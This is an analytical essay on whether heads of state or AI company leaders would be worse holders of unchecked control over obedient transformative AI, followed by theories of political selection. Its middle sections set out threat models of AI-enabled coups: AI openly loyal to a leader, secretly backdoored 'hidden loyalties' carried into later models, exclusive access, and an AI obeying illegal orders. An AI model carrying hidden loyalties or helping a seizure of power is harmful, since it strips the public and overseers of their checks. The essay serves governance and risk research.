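# Political leaders and AI developers as stewards of transformative AI: who gains power, and does politics reward ruthlessness?

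## The question and what a fair comparison has to measure

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its stewards are the people who decide how to build it and what to use it for, whether or not they act on behalf of others. Political leaders and AI company leaders are both well placed for that role. Political leaders are heads of state or government and anyone competing to become one. AI company leaders are the founders, chief executives and controlling owners of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

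One view in the debate over who should control transformative AI is that political leaders would do more harm with it than company leaders if nobody could stop them. Proponents argue that this is because political selection (the process that determines who seeks, wins and keeps political office) favours people with little empathy and a strong wish for power.

Whether political leaders would be worse stewards of transformative AI than AI developers is a separate question from whether politics rewards ruthlessness. Politics might well favour ruthless people, but if founding and running a giant company favours them just as much, political leaders are no worse in that respect. Political leaders might also be worse for reasons that have little to do with how they won office, such as a habit of thinking in terms of national rivalry.

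Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has raised the worry about his own industry. In January 2026 he warned about authoritarian governments and then called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Fortune (2026) reported an interview in which he attributed the rise of a few company leaders to "a certain randomness". If he is right, the case against politicians is slightly stronger, because leaders who rose by luck were not selected for callousness. But a chief executive's account of his own industry is weak evidence, and luck may only have determined who succeeded among people who were already unusual in wanting to run such a company.

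### Obedient AI and unchecked control

Definitions of "transformative AI" differ. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, reserves the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. It also quotes a looser definition given in 2016 by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which covers AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The looser definition fits the present question better because the balance of power could shift long before machines can do every job.

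Obedient AI is AI that reliably does what its controller asks, whether or not the request is good for others. Much AI safety research concerns the opposite case, systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. Obedience removes that danger but leaves the danger of what the controller might ask for. The comparison between politicians and executives depends on AI being at least roughly obedient, because the controller's character matters much less if it isn't.

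Unchecked control is power over advanced AI that no court, board, legislature, army, electorate or rival can limit or remove. Probably no dictator has ever come close to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain why in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, who can all refuse to cooperate. Obedient AI could take over their jobs, and their refusal would then no longer matter. This would make possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters.

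Such control might also last. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) argues that strikes and uprisings would become less effective once machines did the work and the fighting, and that a government run by AI systems could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death. Voters who misjudge a candidate's character today can usually correct the mistake within a few years, but they could not do so under unchecked control.

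### Dark traits and the two kinds of empathy

Psychologists who study callous and exploitative people often work with the dark tetrad, four related personality traits. Narcissism is self-importance and a sense of entitlement. Machiavellianism is a cynical view of other people and a willingness to use them strategically. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive behaviour, and sadism is enjoyment of other people's suffering. The dark triad is the same list without sadism. Everyone has each trait to some degree, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

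These definitions are not specific to politics. An article from the business school IMD applies much the same vocabulary to chief executives. According to the article, researchers call such traits dark because of their effects on other people, and the traits can raise a company's performance as well as damage it. A board that cares about performance may therefore have some reason to promote people with these traits, even though others should worry about such people.

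A fair comparison also has to distinguish affective empathy, which is sharing or caring about what others feel, from cognitive empathy, which is understanding what they feel. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* treats affective empathy as directly restraining harmful behaviour and cognitive empathy as neutral, because people can use it to help or exploit others depending on what they want. According to the literature review *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, understanding other people makes it easier to predict what they will do, and therefore to manipulate or deceive them. A candidate's speech can show that they understand what frightens a crowd without showing whether they care about that fear. The same is true of a founder who reads investors well.

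*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled fourteen studies with 5,328 participants to see how the dark triad relates to affective and cognitive empathy. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Narcissism had a correlation of −0.13 with affective empathy and no statistically significant correlation with cognitive empathy. Machiavellianism had correlations of −0.29 with affective empathy and −0.09 with cognitive empathy.

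This is the expected pattern, in which people with these traits care less about others but understand them more or less as well. The relationships are modest, though. Narcissism is associated with under 2% of the variation in affective empathy, and Machiavellianism with about 8% (the squared correlations). Plenty of narcissistic people care about others roughly as much as anyone does, so it would be a mistake to infer from someone's narcissism that they don't care.

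### Four quantities and a formula

"Who would be worse?" runs together at least four things.

1. The chance that each kind of actor gains unchecked control.
2. The character of those who do.
3. The constraints that remain on them.
4. What power does to them over time.

The available estimates of the chance of unchecked control are guesses, and they measure different things. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over thirty years, compared with perhaps 2% from political trends without AI. His 10% covers both heads of state and company leaders. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of a forecasting group put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at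 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems do not take over themselves. They add that a head of state could seize power instead, but give no probability for that. These two estimates therefore cannot be used to calculate a ratio of political to corporate risk.

Character covers more than empathy. In the same interview, Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence and to open-mindedness, meaning a willingness to let many views develop instead of imposing one. He expects coups by company leaders to be more competent than coups by heads of state. That would favour company leaders as rulers, apart from any difference in empathy. He reasons that AI could make any ruler competent if the ruler listens to it, but that dogmatic people may not listen. He adds that some company leaders are more dogmatic than others.

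The comparison should include constraints even though unchecked control by definition leaves none, because real cases will mostly fall short of that definition, and how far short makes a difference. Davidson argues that a group of ten in charge is better than one person because the ten have to deliberate and compromise, and he also expects slightly weaker selection for psychopaths. Constraints also affect who gets near unchecked control in the first place. Davidson describes American AI companies as unconstrained and the executive branch as poorly constrained.

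Holding power over time could make rulers behave better or worse. Hadshar thinks even well-meaning rulers would lose their incentive to look after other people once their position was safe. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, raises the possibility that a secure ruler surrounded by abundance would behave better because they would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone. Hadshar partly agrees, but points out that spite and fanatical ideology would remain even without a practical motive.

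The four quantities fit into one short formula:

Expected harm = chance of unchecked control × harm expected given unchecked control

The harm expected given control depends on character, remaining constraints and the effects of power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that political leaders have a 6% chance of gaining unchecked control and would then do 10 units of harm on average, while company leaders have a 2% chance. The expected harm from political leaders is 0.6 units (6% of 10). Company leaders would have to do 30 units of harm on average to pose an equal risk, because they are only a third as likely to gain control.

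Measuring harm requires hard choices about how to weigh different kinds of it. Hadshar separates tyranny and atrocity from the loss that occurs when a fairly benign ruler fixes one narrow set of values in place and the world misses out on much better futures. Someone who cares mainly about atrocities will want to know about sadism and revenge, while someone who cares mainly about missed futures will look harder at dogmatism and could rank the same two rulers in the opposite order.

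The formula also separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Where most of the danger lies depends on the whole product, while whether it would be better to move power from one kind of leader to the other depends, in the simplest case, only on the harm each would do once in control. The most obvious way power could move is nationalization, in which a government takes ownership or direct command of AI companies or their work. Hadshar gives a milder example, in which more government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab by a company harder but one by officials easier.

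In the invented example, the two groups pose equal risks of 0.6, or 1.2 in total. If a policy shifts one percentage point of takeover probability from company leaders to political leaders, the risk from political leaders becomes 7% × 10 = 0.7 and the risk from company leaders becomes 1% × 30 = 0.3, so the total drops to 1.0. The policy helps even though it adds to the chance of a takeover by political leaders, who were already the more likely group to take over. If the harm figures were swapped, the same policy would increase the total risk. The claim about political leaders matters for decisions like this, though a real policy could also change the total chance of a takeover.

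### The person who would take control

A fair comparison should focus on the politicians and executives who would seize unchecked control, rather than on the average member of each group. Most politicians and executives will never come near such control, and many would refuse it. In what he labels a rough research note comparing human rulers with AI ones, Davidson argues that the relevant person is the one who "would actually seize power". He suspects that this is a self-obsessed person with dark-triad traits. That suspicion is his judgement, not a measurement, but the argument about whom to compare does not depend on it.

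The argument changes what a group average can establish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 political leaders are ruthless, compared with 50 of 1,000 company leaders. Each ruthless person has a 2% chance of taking unchecked control, and everyone else has a 0.1% chance. On average, the political leaders then produce 2.9 takeovers, 2 of them by ruthless people, and the company leaders produce 1.95, 1 of them by a ruthless person. Ruthlessness is twice as common among the political leaders, but among those who take control, the ruthless shares are proportionally much closer, at 69% and 51%. They would be closer still if the last step selected more strongly for ruthlessness.

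Much of the original difference has moved into the chance of a takeover, which is now about half again as high for the politicians. So a study that finds politicians more callous than executives would bear on how often takeovers happen at least as much as on how bad the resulting ruler is.

The example assumes that the final step filters both groups equally, which may be wrong. A company leader would normally have to seize state power, while a head of state already holds a good part of it and might only need to keep it. Refusing to leave office may take less nerve than seizing power. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible scenarios start with someone who seeks a much more moderate amount of power. If so, the person who ends up in control in either group could be less extreme than the word "coup" suggests.

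A selection effect is a difference between a group and the public that comes from who entered the group, not from what membership did to them. A ruler who behaves callously after ten years in office may have been callous all along or may have become so in office. The callousness supports the claim that political selection is to blame only if it was there before the ruler took office.

People might also take control for reasons other than ruthlessness. Davidson and colleagues list personal aggrandisement, the wish to advance an ideology, and the belief that holding back would lead to something intolerable, such as a global catastrophe. Hadshar allows that a competent person might take power reluctantly, as the lesser of two evils, though she does not think this likely. Davidson and colleagues expressly leave open how common such people are among presidents or chief executives. In March 2025,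 Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, called the moral character of those who would control such AI a critical question and judged all the arguments he had found on it to be very incomplete. He has since offered his own answer.

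## How heads of state and AI company leaders could gain unchecked control of advanced AI

Because soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate, rulers have always had to pay, persuade or frighten enough of them to go along.

Even a coup depends on cooperation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains military coups with an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters can therefore succeed with a small part of the army if they convince the rest that they have already won. But they still have to govern afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one.

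Davidson and colleagues count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. These countries look more vulnerable to executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the limits on their own power. Their example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader still needs human supporters and has to offer them justifications they can accept.

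Only very capable AI could end this dependence. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons research and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

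A head of state is better placed than a company leader to get AI that is openly loyal to one person, at least in the army and the civil service, where it matters most. The formal head of the armed forces has a legitimate reason to demand that military AI follow their orders. Its designers would want it to follow both the law and its commander, but the two can conflict. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI without a clear rule for such conflicts would sometimes obey an illegal order, and that it could be rushed into service during a war or an emergency.

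Existing law may not prevent this. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says the framers of the American Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control over the army but wrote nothing about an army of robots. He is not confident that a literal reading would rule one out.

Company leaders can also gain a loyal AI workforce by replacing their engineers with systems that follow any legal instruction. But those systems work only inside the company, so a leader would need to extend that loyalty to the government or the army to threaten a state.

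One way to gain unchecked control of advanced AI is to give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve the law or its users while advancing someone else's interests. Company leaders are better placed than heads of state to do this, because their companies build the systems that governments and armies would later buy. Once one generation of AI is secretly loyal, it could pass the loyalty on to the generations it helps to build. A head of state has less need for secrecy because, as Davidson points out, a president can act openly by claiming a legitimate reason for each step.

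The need for secrecy makes the company leader's task much harder. They would have to deceive their own staff, outside auditors and the military, and someone might still expose them years later with a better test. Davidson also doubts that a loyalty hidden in one general-purpose system would carry over reliably to the hundreds of specialised systems in a modern army.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested another obstacle, which is that a leader who has hidden a loyalty in an AI system should worry that the system is hiding goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, since a company confident enough to sell the system would already have accepted most of that risk. But he agreed that a company worried about hidden goals would hesitate to push for the army to use its AI, a step that a coup would probably require.

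Company leaders have exclusive access to the most powerful AI more or less by default, because companies use their newest systems internally for months before release. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public and perhaps from most employees, but a chief executive could insist on keeping full access. A head of state would have to intervene in AI development to get the same access, though they could easily use national security as an excuse.

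It is less clear what either of them could do with exclusive access alone. Davidson thinks a head of state would mostly use it for advice on getting loyal AI into the army. A company leader has no army, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a leading company could quickly build an automated force from scratch. The company would need an enormous industrial base, and the government would have to fail to stop it.

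A head of state might therefore need only open loyalty, while a company leader probably needs exclusive access and then either hidden loyalties or factories. The company leader's path has more steps that could fail, which suggests that a company takeover is less likely. Davidson sees considerations on both sides. He calls his 10% estimate for the United States "very made up" and reaches it by imagining a couple of uncertain steps at about 40% each. He then wonders whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or the executive branch could take over.

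### Why the state could be the greater danger

A head of state starts with an army, a police force, courts and the legal power to give companies orders. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how much control the American government has over arms manufacturers it doesn't own. The government is their main customer, grants their security clearances and places its own staff in their facilities. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also make companies disclose their capabilities and put government orders first.

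Bostrom thinks AI companies may be easier targets for nationalization than arms manufacturers, because AI companies could make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for job losses. So a government could gain a company's advantages by taking it over, whereas a company would need something like a coup to gain the government's. I think this asymmetry is the best reason to consider the state the greater danger.

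According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), states have historically used emergencies, including pandemics, security threats and economic shocks, to expand their power through measures that bypass normal democratic checks. It recommends that emergency AI systems expire automatically and that independent boards be able to withdraw permission for them. AI could also reduce a government's need for its citizens. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the resource curse, in which governments that depend on oil or mineral revenue become less accountable to taxpayers. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies might become less accountable too.

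A president commands the army only as long as soldiers obey, and many would refuse an order to abolish the legislature. The army therefore helps a head of state gain unchecked control only once AI or loyalists have replaced the soldiers who would refuse.

Someone other than the head of state might control a state's AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" in a country that wins an AI race, where whoever really controls the AI, perhaps through an engineer's back door, overthrows the political and military leadership. In one fictional scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the government-appointed head of the national AI project seizes power from the president.

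### Why a company's success could be worse

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note its author describes as work in progress, considers an extreme scenario involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do all the economically useful work that people do. If the first project to build AGI then improved it very quickly, the project might get so far ahead that it could disarm every other power and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, and it would decide whether to give power back.

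Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to get that far, because the company's government has far more military force, can monitor the company, and can seize it once it looks dangerous. So far, the note supports the view that the state is the greater danger.

Forethought nevertheless concludes that the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer a government-led project. Democracy is the best way of handling political power that anyone has tried, whereas nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for that purpose. If a company succeeded, either its chief executive or its governing bodies would control the AI. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board and shareholders kept control, the largest shareholders would be a tiny part of society.

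Company leaders are less likely than heads of state to gain unchecked control, but Forethought expects a worse result if they do. However, this compares a company whose internal checks fail with a democracy whose checks hold. If AI lets a chief executive ignore the board, it might also let a president ignore the legislature. The argument is therefore a reason to think that a government project is more likely to stay accountable, but not that a president with unchecked control would rule better than a chief executive with the same power.

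Forethought adds that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power. If legitimacy means a recognised right to rule, this is hard to dispute for elected governments, since the public never chose any company's chief executive. But people might not trust officials more than executives to manage AI, and the survey Forethought cites doesn't show whether they would. It found that 64% of respondents across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project.

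Forethought uses these figures to argue against giving every country a say in such a project. They also make legitimacy look like a weaker safeguard, because a head of state could remove limits on their power and still keep the support of many people who would welcome a strong leader. Legitimacy may even help them do this, since it lets a president act openly while a company leader has to act in secret.

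### Which checks would survive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Why the checks on political and company leaders would fail depends on who enforces them. The table assumes that AI takes over the enforcers' work and obeys the leader they are supposed to restrain. For a company leader, this means AI replaces the company's own staff, since the leader does not control the state.

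| Leader | Check | People who make it work | What happens if the leader's AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leader | Elections | Voters, election officials, and soldiers who accept the result | Voting could continue, but a defeated leader could stay |
| Political leader | Courts | Judges, and the police and officials who carry out rulings | Judges could still rule, but nobody would enforce their rulings |
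| Political leader | Legislature | Members, and officials who follow its laws and budgets | Members could still pass laws, but the leader could ignore them |
| Political leader | Term limits | Officials and soldiers who stop obeying when the term ends | The limit would have no force |
| Company leader | Board | Directors, and staff who would obey a new chief executive | Directors would need outside courts and police to remove the leader |
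| Company leader | Shareholders | Investors, directors and courts | Votes would matter only while outside courts could enforce them |
| Company leader | Staff | Employees who can refuse, resign or report misconduct | The check would disappear with their jobs |
| Company leader | Competitors | Rival companies with comparable AI | The check would survive unless one company gained a long lead |
| Company leader | Regulators | Inspectors, with courts and police behind them | The check would survive while the state stayed independent and understood the AI |

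When a leader replaces people with AI, the checks most likely to survive are those outside the organisation being automated. A company leader faces several of these, including judges and police, because they don't work for the company. A head of state faces almost none, since judges, officials and soldiers all work for the state. The remaining checks are mainly foreign governments and any private companies that still have powerful AI of their own. If the state's own AI were secretly loyal to a company leader, that leader would no longer be at a disadvantage to the head of state.

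Elections could also weaken before AI replaces any officials. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as the way people keep a government's goals in line with their own, and adds that those in power can reverse this influence by restricting speech. A leader with much better AI than the opposition could do the same through surveillance and persuasion.

The results in the table would change if AI followed the law instead of the leader. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse illegal orders, buying military AI from several suppliers, and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. AI that follows the law might be a better check than soldiers, whom a ruler can bribe or frighten. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but they would still help, because Davidson and colleagues think many people would seize power only if an easy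 opportunity came up.

Law-abiding AI is much less useful in an autocracy, where the ruler can usually change the law, and it could even make resistance harder. In the AXRP interview, Filan points out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson concedes that simply locking in the law might lock in too much.

The main check on an autocrat is the need to keep the support of generals, security chiefs and senior officials, since elections, courts and term limits do little. Obedient AI would remove that need. Davidson thinks countries such as China and Russia are at very high risk because their leaders have already completed at least half the steps in an executive coup. AI would mostly make their existing power permanent. His main hope is that other powerful people there notice the danger early enough to act.

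An autocrat can take over a company with few legal obstacles, so company leaders in an autocracy have little prospect of gaining unchecked control unless the autocrat fails to anticipate it. In a democracy, legal protections make a company harder to seize, which keeps powerful AI out of the head of state's sole control but also gives the company's leader more opportunity to become dangerous.

### One project or several

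Some proposals would combine Western AGI development into a single project, probably under close American supervision. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes the overall effect as very unclear, but tentatively calls it "probably net bad" because a single project would concentrate power.

The main attraction of a single Western project is that Western companies would no longer race each other, so they would have less reason to neglect safety. A single project could also spend more on protecting its AI from theft. But it would be a more tempting target, and China might respond by speeding up its own work, so Forethought cannot say whether theft or international racing would increase or decrease.

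It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rivals with both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct, and nobody else in the West would be selling comparable AI. It would also grow closer to the government, because the president's limited attention would be split among fewer projects. Designers could add checks and require the project to sell access widely, but someone could reverse those policies, whereas competing companies have to offer good products to survive.

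Davidson is slightly more open to a single project. In the AXRP interview he says that a very well-designed one could make a coup less likely than current arrangements do, since these place few constraints on companies or on what a president could demand from them. He still expects several regulated projects to be safer. Even two companies would provide much of the benefit, because each could check the other's AI for hidden loyalties and the army could use both. The market still had at least two major companies in 2025, when three accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. However, market share doesn't show how close the companies' best systems are in capability.

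Much of this disagreement depends on how dangerous people think AI would be even if nobody tried to seize power with it. Forethought's note puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept more concentrated power if it meant less racing to develop AI.

A coalition of democracies might be able to run a single AGI project without giving one leader control of it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. Suppose that one leader in ten wants it. A project under a single leader then has a 10% chance of being run by an aspiring autocrat. If nine leaders shared control with equal votes, and their wishes were independent, the chance that at least five of them wanted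 authoritarian rule would be below one in a thousand.

The proposal has nine founding members but gives the United States 52% of the votes, so the American government could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as whom the AI may be loyal to, require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could not make them alone. These rules would have to bind the United States even though it has the most military power of any member. The note's author has since become more hesitant about the proposal, partly because he now thinks a very sudden acceleration in AI progress is less likely.

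### Regulated companies with foreign shareholders

Bostrom proposes keeping AGI in companies that governments would regulate and people all over the world could invest in. Foreign governments could buy shares too, and the host government would promise not to nationalize the companies. He argues that this would build on property laws that already work reasonably well and give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the arrangement.

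Bostrom also disputes the assumption that government ownership is more representative. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares such a project with global stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to almost 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal share in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that global stock ownership is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

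This is a fair point about who benefits, but it is little help in judging the risk of dictatorship. A project in which about 340 million Americans had an equal say would score 0.96, and one that belonged to a single dictator would score almost exactly 1, despite the enormous political difference. Forethought's comparison is more useful here. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people with representation multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from there to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only another 80.

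A company could also be open to investors worldwide and still leave one person in charge, because some shares can carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares have one vote each, and special shares, which founders might receive, have 1,000. If founders held special shares making up 1% of all shares and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed.

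The promise not to nationalize is a harder problem. Forethought considers a company takeover unlikely largely because a government could seize the company in time. Under Bostrom's model, the government could still regulate AI companies and halt the development of more advanced AI, but it would give up some of its ability to seize them. That would reduce the danger from political leaders and increase the danger from company leaders. Bostrom accepts that regulation may be too slow if AI advances very quickly, in which case the outcome would depend more on "the values and competence of the specific individuals who occupy key positions".

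### If governments take control anyway

Governments may take control of AGI whatever anyone recommends, because states exist in large part to protect national security and few technologies would affect it more. National security officials will probably recognize AGI's importance to security before most elected politicians do. They could begin by asking companies informally for information, with existing laws on military technology as an implied threat, and would not need to nationalize anything at first. A company that refused would be in a weak position because the government has power over its staff and offices.

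Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and had some success with missile technology, but they failed to contain cryptography. They might also act too late to control AI if it advanced quickly. Forethought points out that governments could work through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies, as they do for weapons, rather than through a single project. A government that waited until a company alarmed it might still end up with a single project. In a later note on world government, Forethought warns that such a project would be set up in haste.

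If governments take control, the character and constraints of political leaders will matter more and those of company leaders less. But company leaders would still matter, because a government would probably need their staff, computers and knowledge of how the AI works. A head of state and a company leader could therefore act together.

An alliance between a head of state and an AI company leader could be more dangerous than either person alone. The head of state would bring legal authority and an army, and the company leader would bring technical skill and exclusive access to advanced AI. The company leader would not have to hide the plot from the government, and the head of state would not have to force the company to cooperate. Regulators and courts, which seem to be the most durable checks on a company, would then depend on a government that was part of the plot.

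But the partners would have good reason to distrust each other. Davidson and colleagues note that a successful coup leader could use AI to replace even their closest allies. The head of state could have the company leader arrested, while the company leader might have hidden a loyalty in the AI that the head of state relied on. Either might refuse the alliance for fear of being discarded. If they went ahead, whichever of them the AI actually obeyed would end up with unchecked control.

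## Theories of political selection, and whether they also apply to company founders

Whoever gains unchecked control of advanced AI will probably have first become a head of state or a company leader in the ordinary way. Three filters determine who holds these positions: who wants power, who wins it, and who keeps it for long. Low affective empathy could help at one filter and hurt at another, so a theory about a single filter can't establish that politics as a whole rewards ruthlessness.

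Most of the relevant theories concern competence, honesty or incentives. None is really about empathy, so applying each one to empathy requires an extra assumption.

### Who wants power

Voters can end up with bad politicians even if every voter prefers good ones. *Bad politicians* (Caselli and Morelli, 2004) explains this with a model of who chooses to stand for office. Able people have more to lose by leaving private life, so they may not stand.

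In the model, an able citizen earns k in private life and a less able citizen earns 1, where k is greater than 1. Office is worth R to whoever holds it, counting pay, status and satisfaction. Standing costs c, and the candidate wins with probability P. An able citizen who stands can expect

P × R + (1 − P) × k − c

and one who stays at home gets k. (Taxes fall on everybody equally, so they cancel out.) Subtracting k from both sides shows that an able citizen stands only if

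P × (R − k) ≥ c

Some less able citizens campaign well enough to pass for able ones, so they have the same chance of winning. They stand if P × (R − 1) ≥ c, where P is the chance of winning, R is the value of office, 1 is what they earn outside politics and c is the cost of standing. This condition is easier to meet than the one for able citizens, who give up higher earnings. Suppose that office is worth 5, an able person earns 4, a less able person earns 1, standing costs 0.5 and the chance of winning is 40%. The able person's expected gain is 0.4 × (5 − 4) = 0.4, which doesn't cover the cost. The less able person's expected gain is 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 1.6, so only the less able person stands.

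Better-informed voters would not fully solve this problem, because they can only choose among the people who run for office. But if holding office is rewarding enough, able people run and voters tend to elect them.

The same reasoning applies to honesty, because a dishonest person can get more out of office than an honest one, which makes their R higher. It extends to callousness only if callous people also get more out of office. That seems plausible for people who enjoy dominating others, but less so for people who merely lack affective empathy, since not caring about others is no reason to want to govern them. Someone who cares a great deal about others might want office more than most, because of the good they could do with it.

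The economist Timothy Besley made these motives explicit in a 2005 model. According to a set of lecture slides, *The Elusive Quest for Good Politicians*, he assumes that good politicians care about public service and wages, while bad ones care about wages and rents. Rents are what a politician can extract from office beyond their pay, such as perks and bribes. The share of bad politicians then increases with the ratio

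(rents + wages) ÷ (public service + wages)

It also increases if good people's prospects outside politics improve relative to bad people's.

Paying politicians more can therefore help or hurt. If rents are worth 6, public service 2 and wages 2, the ratio is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, and raising wages to 10 reduces it to about 1.3. But if rents are worth 2 and public service 6, the same raise increases the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75, because the extra money mostly attracts people who weren't very interested before. It isn't obvious how control of obedient AI would change the ratio, because that control would be worth an enormous amount both to someone who wanted to exploit it and to someone who wanted to cure diseases with it.

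Caselli and Morelli also explain why similar countries can have very different politicians. Bad politicians lower the prestige of the whole profession, which discourages good people from joining it. They can also keep the rewards of office low so that they face weaker competition at the next election. So a country that starts with bad politicians may keep having them.

That result depends on rewards being slow to change. If politicians could always raise their own rewards as soon as they took office, able people would expect this and stand for office. In American state legislatures between 1980 and 1998, Caselli and Morelli found that nominal salaries changed in only 41% of the state-years they examined, and 83% of the changes came in election years. These figures make the assumption more believable, but they don't show that low pay keeps good people out. Caselli and Morelli also construct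 a version of their model in which politicians can change their rewards at any time, but a low-quality majority keeps them low forever to shut out better candidates.

### Who wins it

The best-known argument that the contest for power favours bad people is in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944). Hayek was replying to people who thought that totalitarianism had turned out badly only because thugs happened to introduce it, and that decent people could have run the same system well.

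Hayek argues that a would-be dictator who wants to direct all of society toward one goal needs a large group of supporters who agree on that goal. He thinks agreement is easiest to find among less educated people, whose views he expects to be more alike. The dictator can then enlarge the group with gullible people who will accept whatever they hear often enough. A common enemy holds the group together, because people find it easier to agree on hating someone than on a constructive goal.

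Hayek then argues that among officials, "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Pursuing the goal by any means requires acts that ordinary morality forbids, such as shooting hostages. Decent people don't want jobs that involve such acts, so unscrupulous people take them, and the highest positions go to those who have done these jobs well.

The claim about less educated people is weak, and Hayek calls its premise only "probably true". The argument about officials is much better and doesn't depend on that claim. It assumes only that some jobs require cruelty and that those jobs lead to the top. Both assumptions were true of the Gestapo, but neither is normally true of a career in a democratic parliament. A politician there might have to betray an ally or smear an opponent, but doesn't have to torture anyone. Hayek was writing about totalitarian systems and contrasted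 them with liberal ones, so people who cite him against politicians in general go further than he did.

His argument also explains a regime's later rulers better than its first one, because the person who starts a totalitarian movement hasn't risen through its secret police, while their successors may well have. If obedient AI did the cruel jobs, people could no longer earn promotion by doing them, though the ruler who gave the AI its orders might still have risen under the old system.

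Elections could instead favour trustworthy people, because a democratic politician needs colleagues, donors, volunteers and voters, who can all withhold their support from someone they don't trust. But needing such a broad coalition could also reward people who only seem trustworthy, and someone with low affective empathy and good cognitive empathy might be very good at seeming so.

The objection is right that callous candidates can pretend to care, but voters can still screen many of them out. Suppose that 20 out of 100 candidates are callous, and that voters support only those who seem caring. If voters judge each candidate correctly 80% of the time, 64 of the 80 caring candidates pass, along with 4 of the 20 callous ones. The callous share falls from 20% to about 6%. If the callous candidates are better actors and half of them pass, their share is 10 out of 74, or about 14%. It stays at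 20% only if callous candidates seem caring as often as caring ones do.

Elections can therefore reduce callousness even if voters aren't very good judges of character, but only if voters want a caring leader. Some may prefer a leader who is ruthless toward foreigners, criminals or the other party, and Hayek's point about common enemies then applies to democracies too. A candidate could then gain support by being openly harsh to some people while seeming warm to everyone else.

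*Politics, Selection and the Public Interest; Besley's benevolent despot*, a reply to Besley in the *Review of Austrian Economics*, raises the possibility that selection could also affect people's dispositions. If voters reward trustworthy people, an ambitious person has a reason to become trustworthy, which may be easier than pretending throughout a career. It also raises the question of whether it makes sense to select politicians for competence before solving the problem of their motives. The question is worth asking about anyone who might gain unchecked control, because a competent but callous ruler could do more damage than an incompetent one.

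### Who keeps it

Selectorate theory is about what leaders must do to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues summarized it in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001) and presented it in full in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the group whose support the ruler needs. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was nearly the entire electorate, but the winning coalition was far smaller.

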